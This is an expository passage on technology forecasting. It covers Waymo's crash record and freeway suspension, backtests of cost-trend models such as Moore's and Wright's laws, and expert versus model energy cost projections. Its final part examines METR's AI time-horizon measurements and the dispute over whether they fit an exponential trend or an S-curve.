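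Waymo's cars now appear to be safer than human drivers on the roads where they operate. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles up to June 2026 (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, 2026). The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (*Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, TechSpot, 2026). The institute found reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco (*Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that such totals are hard to interpret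 because Waymo keeps changing its software, so some of the miles were driven with versions no longer in use.

Driverless cars still have trouble with rare situations. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to get around police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. On 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides across the country. Similar incidents in May had already led to a suspension, and Waymo's repairs had not solved the problem. The company had been using freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

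Waymo's half a million rides a week are about 70,000 a day, or 7% of the million a day it spoke of in 2018. Whether the forecasts of 2015 to 2018 have come true late or not at all depends on what the forecasters meant. Driverless cars have carried paying passengers through a large city, but nobody can yet buy a car that goes anywhere without a driver. Reimer would not call Waymo's service autonomous, because remote staff help the cars when they run into difficulty. Forecasters who want to learn from the result have to define their terms beforehand.

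### Obstacles that stop, delay or raise costs

An obstacle stops a technology if it permanently keeps performance below the useful level. It delays a technology if people overcome it later than forecasters expected. It raises the cost if the technology works but fewer people can afford it or prefer it to the alternatives.

These have different effects on a forecast. Suppose a technology needs five more doublings to become useful and has been doubling every two years, so at that rate it will be useful in ten years. A problem that takes three years to solve moves the date to year 13. One that halves the growth rate from now on moves it to year 20. If an obstacle stops growth after the fourth doubling, the technology never becomes useful, but the data for the first eight years look the same as they would without the obstacle. If the technology arrives on time at three times the expected price,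 the forecast of the date is correct, but a forecast of sales may be far too high.

Rare situations on the road delayed driverless cars. Changing safety rules and difficult construction raised the cost of nuclear power, which still supplies about a tenth of the world's electricity. It is less clear whether fusion has been delayed or stopped. Tokamaks have not set a new record in Wurzel and Hsu's list for three decades, so someone who looked only at the triple product might conclude that an obstacle had stopped them. If SPARC or ITER performs as planned, those three decades will count as a delay. Nobody can know that a stalled technology has stopped for good unless a physical law rules out further progress or everyone who might pay for it has given up.

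One kind of obstacle can also turn into another. A delay in building a reactor raises its cost because the utility owes more interest. At 10% a year, each dollar borrowed at the start grows to a debt of $1.61 after five years and $2.59 after ten. If the cost rises far enough, the utility abandons the plant, and the obstacle becomes permanent for that plant. In fusion, cost caused delay instead, because the price of the next machine was a large part of what held it up. Ford's engineers may have faced the same technical problems as Waymo's, but the delay ended Ford's project, while Waymo's parent company could afford to wait.

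Even solar power met an obstacle in the mid-2000s, when manufacturers ran short of purified silicon and panels stopped getting cheaper for several years. Subsidies kept installations growing, and prices fell quickly once new silicon factories opened. People who describe the growth of solar power seldom mention the shortage because it turned out not to matter much, but a forecaster in 2007 could not have been sure of that.

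### Cases chosen in hindsight

This section covers these four technologies because their forecasts failed in striking ways. They help show how forecasts fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often. Forecasts were too optimistic for three of them and too pessimistic for one, but that doesn't mean three in four forecasts of new technologies are too optimistic. A different selection, such as solar power, mobile phones, DNA sequencing and batteries, could have given the opposite impression.

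Accurate forecasts rarely attract attention. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer found that the *World Energy Outlooks* had largely been right about the world's total energy demand, and Birol claimed the same for hydropower and wind, but few people outside the field have seen charts of these forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's collection of failed forecasts is selective in the same way, since it includes only forecasts that were wrong. A collection of trends that did flatten on schedule would be just as easy to assemble, but less entertaining to read.

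Suppose that out of 1,000 forecasts, 900 turn out roughly right, 60 much too high and 40 much too low. An author who wants memorable examples for a book will take them from the 100 that missed, so readers will see a failure rate of 100% when the true rate is 10%. They would see the same thing if the true rate were 90%, so readers can't infer the true rate from the book.

Whether a technology looks like a success or a failure also depends on when the judgment is made. In 2018, a list of technologies about to succeed might have included driverless cars. In late 2023, after California had suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary, driverless cars would have fitted a list of failures. In 2026 they look like a technology that came late and is still incomplete. The verdict on fusion may change too.

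Hindsight also makes the obstacles look more obvious than they were. The causes of rising nuclear costs are easy to list now, but forecasters in the 1960s had many other worries that came to little. One was that the world would run short of uranium. Several governments spent heavily on reactors that would breed their own fuel, but the shortage never came. A forecaster who took every plausible obstacle seriously would have been right about construction costs but wrong about uranium, and would probably have dismissed solar power because it produces no electricity at night.

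To find out how often young technologies stall, researchers would have to choose a sample of them without regard to how they turned out, and then count how many stalled.

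## Backtests of simple trend forecasts on many technologies

Nobody seems to have drawn such a sample of young technologies. The nearest substitute is a large collection of cost histories. Researchers backtest one forecasting rule on every history they can find. They go back to a past year, forecast later costs from the data available then, and compare the forecasts with what happened. This shows how often the rule misses and by how much.

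### Pooling the misses

Farmer and Lafond began with yearly records for 66 products, including transistors, solar modules, beer and many industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They used the six most recent yearly figures each time to forecast every later year they could check, up to twenty years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts.

Farmer and Lafond divided each forecast error by the technology's own volatility to put all 53 technologies on the same scale. A simple average of the errors would mean little, because some technologies are far more erratic than others. The cost of DNA sequencing typically ended a year more than a factor of two away from where its average yearly change would have put it, whereas the figures for milk were off by about 2%. A 30% error in a forecast for next year would therefore be very surprising for milk but ordinary for DNA sequencing.

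The 6,391 forecasts overlap, so they are not independent tests. A record of twenty yearly prices yields 105 forecasts under this scheme, and one unusual year distorts dozens of them. To allow for the overlap, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of artificial datasets of the same size and shape, and checked whether the real errors were unusual compared with the simulated ones.

### Cost as a random walk with drift

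Their model describes the natural logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t-1) + μ + n_t

In a random walk model, the logarithm of the price changes each year by the constant μ, as in Moore's law, plus a random shock n_t of typical size K. The more traditional method fits a straight line through all the points on a logarithmic scale. If a shortage pushes a price up by 20%, a forecaster using the fitted line expects the price to return to the line, while one using the random walk applies the next change to the higher price. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

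To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster takes the average of the last m yearly changes as an estimate of μ and extends it from the latest cost. The error then has two parts:

error = τ · (true μ - estimated μ) + the sum of the next τ shocks

If the shocks are independent, their sum has a variance of τK². The estimate of μ has a variance of K²/m, and because the forecaster multiplies it by τ, it contributes τ²K²/m. Together they give

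expected squared error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the brackets would remain even if the forecaster knew the trend perfectly. The second comes from estimating the trend from a short record, and it grows with the square of the horizon. The two are equal when the horizon is as long as the record.

The forecaster also has to estimate K, which multiplies the expected squared error (in units of the estimated K²) by (m - 1)/(m - 3). As a result, the errors follow a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution.

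Real errors were larger than this formula predicts, because shocks tend to come in runs. A year in which costs fall unusually fast is often followed by another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting part of each shock carry over into the next year:

n_t = v_t + θ · v_(t-1)

Here the v's are independent and θ measures the carry-over. For long records and horizons, Lafond and colleagues approximate the increase in expected squared error as a factor of (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). This factor is 1.9 when θ is 0.63, the value that best matched the observed errors.

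That value of θ is well above the average of about 0.25 that Farmer and Lafond got when they estimated θ for each technology separately, but the errors were too large for a θ that low. The higher value may be compensating for other faults in the model, such as not allowing for changes in trend. It still describes well how wrong forecasts have been. When Farmer and Lafond rescaled the errors for volatility, horizon and carry-over, the errors for all the technologies and horizons fell close to a single Student curve, and the remaining differences were no larger than chance would produce.

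They also tested whether older data improve forecasts. Errors kept shrinking as the record grew from four yearly changes to sixteen, at roughly the rate the formula predicts. If trends changed often, forecasts based on only the last few years would have done better. Fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data to test records longer than sixteen changes.

### Five yearly changes against twenty

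Suppose a technology costs 100 today and its cost has been falling with μ = -0.10, or a little under 10% a year. Its shocks have a typical size of 0.10, about normal for a technology improving at that speed. The table gives 95% ranges from the formula without carry-over.

| Years ahead | Middle forecast | Range after 5 yearly changes | Range after 20 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 67 to 123 | 73 to 112 |
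| 5 | 61 | 25 to 146 | 36 to 102 |
| 10 | 37 | 8 to 168 | 16 to 83 |
| 20 | 14 | 0.8 to 217 | 3.6 to 51 |

The two forecasters' middle forecasts are identical, and the longer record makes little difference for next year. At ten years, the forecaster with the short record must allow for anything from a twelvefold fall to a two-thirds rise. Not knowing the trend accounts for two-thirds of this forecaster's expected squared error, compared with one-third for the forecaster who has seen twenty changes.

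Carry-over between shocks widens the forecast ranges. With θ at 0.63, the ten-year range becomes roughly 5 to 266 on the short record and 12 to 109 on the long one, although the formula is only approximate for a record as short as five changes. The chance that the technology is no cheaper in ten years is then about 12% on the short record and 3% on the long one.

The slow early phase is statistically hard to forecast because there are usually only a few years of data, so the range of reasonable forecasts includes both a revolution and a disappointment. But the formula has no term for how far a technology is from being useful, so one that is still a hundred times too expensive after twenty years of steady price falls is easier to forecast than one that is nearly affordable but has been on sale for only five years.

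Fast-improving technologies have bigger shocks. A line fitted to the 53 technologies gives a K of about 0.10 for a slow technology (μ = -0.10) and about 0.40 for a fast one (μ = -0.50). This makes forecasts of the fast technology's cost much less precise, but not forecasts of the date at which it will reach a given cost. With twenty yearly changes, and ignoring carry-over, the typical error ten years ahead is nearly four years of progress for the slow technology and about three for the fast one.

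All these ranges assume that the model is right. Analysts forecasting the cost of electrolysers, the machines that split water into hydrogen and oxygen, can reasonably assume either that all designs and regions share one learning curve or that each has its own. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that these two assumptions lead to materially different cost forecasts, even with the same learning rate.

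### Moore's law against Wright's law

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues had earlier compared six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using fitted lines instead of random walks. Wright's law, based on cumulative production, forecast best, and Moore's law, based on time, was nearly as accurate. A formula based only on the current year's production did worse at short horizons. An extra variable often fits noise when records are short, and a formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

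Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. A forecaster deciding how far to trust an extrapolation should therefore spend more time on how erratic the technology has been than on which formula to use.

Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison of Wright's law and Moore's law on 51 technologies, modeling each as a random walk. They gave Wright's law a large advantage by supplying the production figures for the years being forecast. Its forecasts were still only slightly better, and the two laws' errors were usually in the same direction and of similar size.

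The reason is that cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out the ups and downs of individual years. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the smoothing:

volatility of cumulative production ≈ volatility of yearly production · √tanh(g/2)

Here g is the growth rate of production, and tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is close to g/2 when g is small. If production grows by 10% a year and its growth typically varies by ten percentage points, the growth of cumulative production varies by only about two percentage points. Cumulative production is then almost a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so knowing it adds little to knowing the date. For solar modules, Wright's law combined with past production growth gives a yearly change of -0.1209 in the logarithm of price, and Moore's law gives -0.1213.

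Production may still affect cost despite the near tie. Telling the laws apart would take many cases in which production suddenly sped up or collapsed, and Nagy and colleagues had too few. Using Wright's law to forecast the cost in a particular year also requires forecasting production, which adds an error that these backtests leave out. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* notes that the uptake of small-scale technologies such as heat pumps is especially hard to project when they are new and records are short.

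### Trend forecasts against experts and energy models

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) applied the random-walk version of Wright's law to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers. For the first three, most later costs fell inside the 95% ranges. The forecasts were poorer for electrolysers, but the cost record for electrolysers was short and erratic, so the ranges were wide.

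They then looked at 2,905 projections from the large economic models that inform climate policy. The average projection was that the cost of building solar power systems would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and every projection was below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. After ten years, a system would cost 77% of its original price at the average projected rate, but 20% at the actual rate.

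The comparison is slightly biased against the models. Their builders call the results projections, not forecasts, and had to estimate how much solar power people would install, whereas Way and colleagues used the actual figures in their backtests. But Way and colleagues also report that a Wright's law forecast of 2020 solar costs, published in 2010, was far more accurate than any of the model projections.

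Many of the models contained Wright's law too, but their builders had added limits on how fast solar power could spread and floors below which its cost could not fall. These constraints made the forecasts worse, as actual costs fell below one floor after another. Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for such floors. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

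Experts did no better than simple trend forecasts in a comparison covering six energy technologies. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) scored experts' probability forecasts and forecasts from four versions of Moore's and Wright's laws against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years after the forecast date. The laws' ranges contained the actual cost much more often, partly because experts tended to give narrower ranges. The laws' middle forecasts were also closer to the average observed cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by the Italian climate research centre CMCC.

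Expert forecasts and trend forecasts both underestimated how fast costs would fall in nearly every case. But in Farmer and Lafond's much broader sample, progress was somewhat slower than predicted when forecasts looked more than eleven years ahead, so there is no general rule that trend forecasts are too cautious. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and market forces across the energy sector pushed costs down during their test period. If they are right, the results for the six technologies are not independent and amount to something closer to one test than six. Someone who forecasts several related technologies also cannot count on the errors cancelling out.

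Experts may be more useful when a technology is too new to have a trend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be customised for each site, without estimating costs. Researchers then look up how quickly costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. When they tried this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs. But the researchers already knew that all three technologies had reached the market.

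### How the solar forecasts turned out

Farmer and Lafond started from a 2013 solar module price of $0.82 per watt and assumed it would keep falling by about 10% a year, which gave a middle forecast of 45 cents for 2019. *Ray of Hope?*, Van Reenen's presentation on Chinese solar subsidies, shows that the price had dropped below 50 cents by then, close to the forecast.

Prices later fell below the middle forecast. For 2024 the method gives 27 cents, with a 95% range from about 6 cents to $1.24. Chinese factories were selling modules for around 10 cents that year, or about 8 cents in 2013 money, near the bottom of that range. Many of the factories were selling at a loss, so production costs had not fallen quite as far as prices.

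Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast the cost of electricity from household solar panels in 2020. Their central forecast was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. They expected electricity from large solar plants to cost about two-thirds as much, or 4 cents, with a range of 2 to 8. The International Renewable Energy Agency's average for large plants completed in 2020 was 5.7 cents, so the forecast was somewhat too optimistic but within its stated error.

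These are good results, though a range from 6 cents to $1.24 is so wide that the outcome was likely to fall inside it. Even with decades of data, the uncertainty remains large. Way and colleagues' 95% range for solar electricity in 2050 runs from $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour, even assuming a single path of rapid installation.

### Scoring published predictions

Most published technology forecasts predict events, such as the arrival of a new kind of weapon, so researchers have to score them as hits or misses. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) extracted 81 predictions for 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000, including one novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each prediction had come true, and could give partial credit.

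Kott and Perconti also summarise earlier studies, including a 2013 study by Fye and coworkers and a 2002 study by Albright that scored predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000.

| Study | Years ahead | Share judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and coworkers | 1 to 10 | 38–39% |
| Fye and coworkers | 11 or more | 14% |
| Albright, computers and communications | 33 | about 80% |
| Albright, other fields | 33 | under 50% |
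| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 | 76% |

The gap between 14% and 76% is probably due in large part to the scoring rules. Fye and coworkers counted a hit only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. A prediction made in 1996 for 2020 would have had to come true between about 2013 and 2027. Kott and Perconti asked only whether anyone in the world had a tested prototype, a product on sale or an experimental deployment by 2020, so a weapon that appeared in 2005 would count as a hit. They had also removed predictions too vague to judge and dropped caveats from the rest.

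A hit rate doesn't show whether forecasters expected too much or too little, and someone who predicted only safe things would score very well. Most of the 81 statements say that something will exist by 2020, so they can be wrong only by being too optimistic. The count leaves out the opposite error, a technology that arrived without anyone having predicted it. Kott and Perconti consider this omission the most serious limitation of their study, and it affects most of the literature.

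In both long-range studies, forecasts were more accurate for information technologies than for other technologies. Kott and Perconti found that forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and command systems, scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright attributed the similar gap in the 1967 predictions to sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost in computing and communications, which forecasters could extend. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judges *MIT Technology Review*'s picks of breakthrough technologies to have been poor, and similarly suggests that forecasters would do better to look for technologies that are already improving rapidly than for exciting science.

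### Which technologies have a cost record

Farmer and Lafond's backtest covers 53 of their original 66 technologies. They dropped the other 13, including nuclear electricity, because they failed a test for falling costs. That test used each technology's whole history, including years that the backtest then treated as unknown. A forecaster in 1970 could not have excluded nuclear power for later becoming more expensive. The error formula therefore applies to technologies that keep improving over the long run, and a forecaster doesn't yet know whether a young technology is one of them. Way and colleagues write that the vast majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation.

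The selection starts even earlier, because a technology can be tested only if someone recorded its data. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, so a product abandoned after four years could not appear. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias in their data, which they took from published studies of learning curves, where researchers had reason to pick products that showed such a curve. Farmer and Lafond's sample is also lopsided. They class 39 of their 53 technologies as chemicals, a group that includes metals, and many of those series come from a single book published in 1972.

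The data include sudden breaks in trend, and the error ranges allow for them, but only as often as they happened to these technologies. Suppose an obstacle halts one technology in fifty. A random sample of 53 would contain no example of it about a third of the time (0.98^53 = 0.34), and error rates calculated from that sample would not reflect it. A sample of technologies that survived is even more likely to contain no example.

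Most of the records also track costs, and a product has a cost record only once someone makes it regularly. Fusion power stations have never had a market price, and driverless cars had none during the years when forecasters were most wrong about them. Technologies that stalled before their first sale are therefore missing from the data. Cost records can also miss progress. Televisions, for example, improved enormously in ways their price does not show.

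Backtests on performance are rarer. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes one in which researchers fitted Moore's law to transistor counts for computer processors from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. Every actual count in those four years fell within the forecast range. This result is encouraging but limited, because the test was short and used one of the steadiest trends on record, and the range may have been too wide. A performance measure with an upper limit, such as a solar panel's efficiency, would need a different model.

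## Measured trends in AI capability and the dispute over their shape

Forecasters rely on measures of AI performance because a record of costs would miss most of what has changed. Most of these measures have an upper limit. If a test reports the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, scores must level off by 100%, even if models keep improving at the same rate. In March 2025, METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced a measure without such a limit. It rates a model by its "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's chart of time horizons is the best-known evidence that AI capability grows exponentially, and much of the dispute over the shape of the trend is about this chart.

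### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and works out how long each takes a human expert. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For tasks without reliable timings, METR mostly uses an expert's estimate.

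An AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 - p)) = β · (log2(h) - log2(t))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a human a time t, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. (This curve describes one model's results on tasks of different lengths. It is separate from the question of whether horizons follow an S-curve over the years.)

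For a model with a horizon of one hour, whose odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, the curve gives these chances:

| Time the task takes a human | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

METR also reports the 80% horizon, which is 15 minutes in this example. The curve has only two adjustable numbers and every result affects both, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. METR (2026) notes that a model that improves at long tasks can get a lower 80% horizon, because the fitted curve becomes less steep.

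A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the odds on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also describe someone new to the project, who would need longer than a colleague who already knew it.

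### The doubling time and its revisions

METR's first analysis found that the longest time horizon among models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Growth per year, enlarged suite |
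|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The new tasks lowered the time horizons of two 2023 versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. These changes shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

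The evidence that growth sped up after 2023 is fairly good. The 95% range for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, while the range for the whole record, on the original tasks, is 162 to 223. The 89-day figure is weaker, because it depends on fewer models and METR gave no range for it. Forecasts depend heavily on which doubling time is used. Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. After two years, that would grow to about 70 hours if it doubled every 196 days, or to almost 1,600 hours, about nine months of full-time work, if it doubled every 89 days.

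### Running out of hard tasks

By early 2026, METR had too few tasks that the best models could not do. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, its estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

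In May, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a range from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five tasks in the suite were that long. If a model passes three out of five tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that length, and it had almost no longer ones. METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

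With so few failures, the estimates also depend more on how analysts fit the curve. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its fitting method had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The results were consistent with a model roughly on trend or with a much better one.

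METR published a new suite in November 2026, with tasks that it estimated would take people far longer. Its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

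That is about 110 days, slower than January's estimate of 89 days and faster than the 131-day figure. METR changed both the tasks and the set of models between January's estimate and the new one, so the difference isn't evidence of a slowdown. The new figure also depends heavily on human times, most of which are estimated rather than measured in the new suite.

### An S-curve with its turning point in June 2025

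Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data support a levelling-off about as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had classed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR's own logistic fit had put the inflection point far in the future.

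A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, which for the fitted curve is 6 June 2025. The best models released just before and just after that date had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on METR's original tasks, so the curve must level off at around 200 minutes.

Ge and colleagues also offered a reason why growth might look exponential and then stop. They split a model's ability into two parts. Base ability comes mainly from training on more data with larger models. Reasoning ability comes from further training in working through a problem step by step, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in September 2024. They multiplied the two:

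horizon = γ1 · base · (1 + γ2 · reasoning)

Base and reasoning each follow a separate S-curve over time, and the fit determines the constants γ1 and γ2. For a model without reasoning, the bracket equals 1. If base ability alone gives a horizon of ten minutes and γ2 · reasoning is 4, the horizon is 50 minutes. The fit put the turning point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, reasoning became the main source of progress just as base ability began to level off, and progress will stall unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives.

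Ge and colleagues supported this with a theorem about S-curves multiplied together. It concerns k curves whose turning points come at regular intervals of α, where α is at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x - α) · σ(x - 2α) · … · σ(x - kα), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(-x))

Up to time zero, all k curves are still growing exponentially, so the product grows roughly as e^(kx). Between time zero and the last turning point, it is approximately

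f(x) ≈ exp(-(α/2) · (k - x/α)²)

The growth rate is then k - x/α, which falls steadily to zero. After the last turning point, the product stays between 25% and 100% of its ceiling. For example, if three components each double every year, the product grows eightfold a year at first, fourfold once one component has levelled off, twofold after the second, and stops growing after the third.

The theorem is correct, but it describes METR's record poorly. It predicts growth that slows as each component levels off, whereas the measured doubling time got shorter after 2023. New components would have to start contributing later to reproduce that shortening, as reasoning does in the fitted formula, but in the theorem all the components grow from the beginning.

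Ge and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it, and that their formulas had more adjustable parameters than METR's. They also acknowledged that they had not verified that the two abilities multiply and had left out many other causes of progress. They considered continued exponential growth plausible and wanted mainly to show how fragile the forecasts were.

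### Fitting minutes and fitting logarithms

METR and Ge et al. reached opposite conclusions from much the same data mainly because they measured errors differently. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge et al. minimised squared errors in minutes.

One curve might put GPT-4 at half a minute instead of METR's estimate of 5.4 minutes. Another might put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 190 minutes instead of 173.

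| Mistake | Size as a ratio | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 at 0.5 minutes, not 5.4 | wrong by a factor of 11 | 24 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 190 minutes, not 173 | wrong by 10% | 289 | 0.02 |

When errors are measured in minutes, the 10% mistake counts twelve times as much as the elevenfold one. The last few models therefore almost entirely determine the fit, and the years of growth from seconds to minutes hardly affect it. The horizons of the best models in 2025 were 56, 94, 109, 138 and 173 minutes. On a linear scale, those points lie close to a straight line, and the middle of a logistic curve is also nearly straight. On a logarithmic scale, the same points show no slowdown. The horizon tripled in 268 days, doubling every 165 days, which is faster than the average since 2019.

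METR's error ranges support the logarithmic fit. The range is 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5, so each estimate could be wrong by about a factor of two in either direction. In minutes, however, GPT-5's range is 27 times as wide. A least-squares fit in minutes assumes the two estimates are equally precise, so the least certain horizons influence it most.

This also explains why the logistic curve appeared to fit so much better. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. METR's line was bound to do worse on this measure because METR had not chosen it to minimise errors in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair.

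### The fitted curve against later models

Models released since then have gone far beyond the ceiling of about 3.3 hours.

| Model | Estimated horizon | 95% range | Multiple of the fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | at least 4.8 |
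| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | | about 12 |

Opus 4.5 alone would not have settled the matter, because its range includes the ceiling. METR first published a horizon for Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on Ge and colleagues' paper. The entire range for Opus 4.6 in the table is above the ceiling, and the change of task suite cannot explain the gap. Even if the larger suite had raised the ceiling by 55%, as it did GPT-5's horizon, the ceiling would be about 5.2 hours, still just below the bottom of that range.

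The formula with separate base and reasoning abilities did better, but it was also too low. Ge and colleagues' forecast from it stayed close to METR's older trend, which doubles every 196 days, until July 2026, when both would have been at roughly six hours. Mythos Preview had passed six hours by May, so METR's older trend was too low as well. The results for Opus 4.6 can't show which exponential is right. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Growth from Opus 4.5's level would by then have reached 7 hours with doubling every 196 days and 9.6 hours with doubling every 89 days, and both figures are well inside the range for Opus 4.6.

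The later models' results refute the S-curve with a turning point in June 2025. Its ceiling was too low, as is common in fits to early data. The results are still consistent with a later slowdown in AI progress. If horizons follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, a model at 40 hours is only 4% below the pure exponential, and METR's estimates are far too rough to detect that difference. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the turning point would then be less than a year and a half away. METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its data, partly because early data leave the ceiling so uncertain.

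The gains of 2026 also do not rule out the idea that progress needs repeated breakthroughs, because its supporters can add a third component for whatever drove those gains. The idea would be easier to test if they named the components in advance and predicted when each would level off.

### Whether every doubling is an equal step

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate from the same set of answers. In its simplest form, their version of the curve is

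log(p / (1 - p)) = a - β · f(log2(t))

Here a is the model's ability, and f converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for an AI. METR's method in effect makes f a straight line, while Nguyen and Fithian allow any f that never decreases.

The fitted f was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI models than shorter ones. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. When Nguyen and Fithian tested both versions on groups of tasks left out of the fit, their curve predicted success better than the straight line on all twelve scores. Much of the gain came from GPT-4-era models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, while the two methods nearly agreed for the strongest models.

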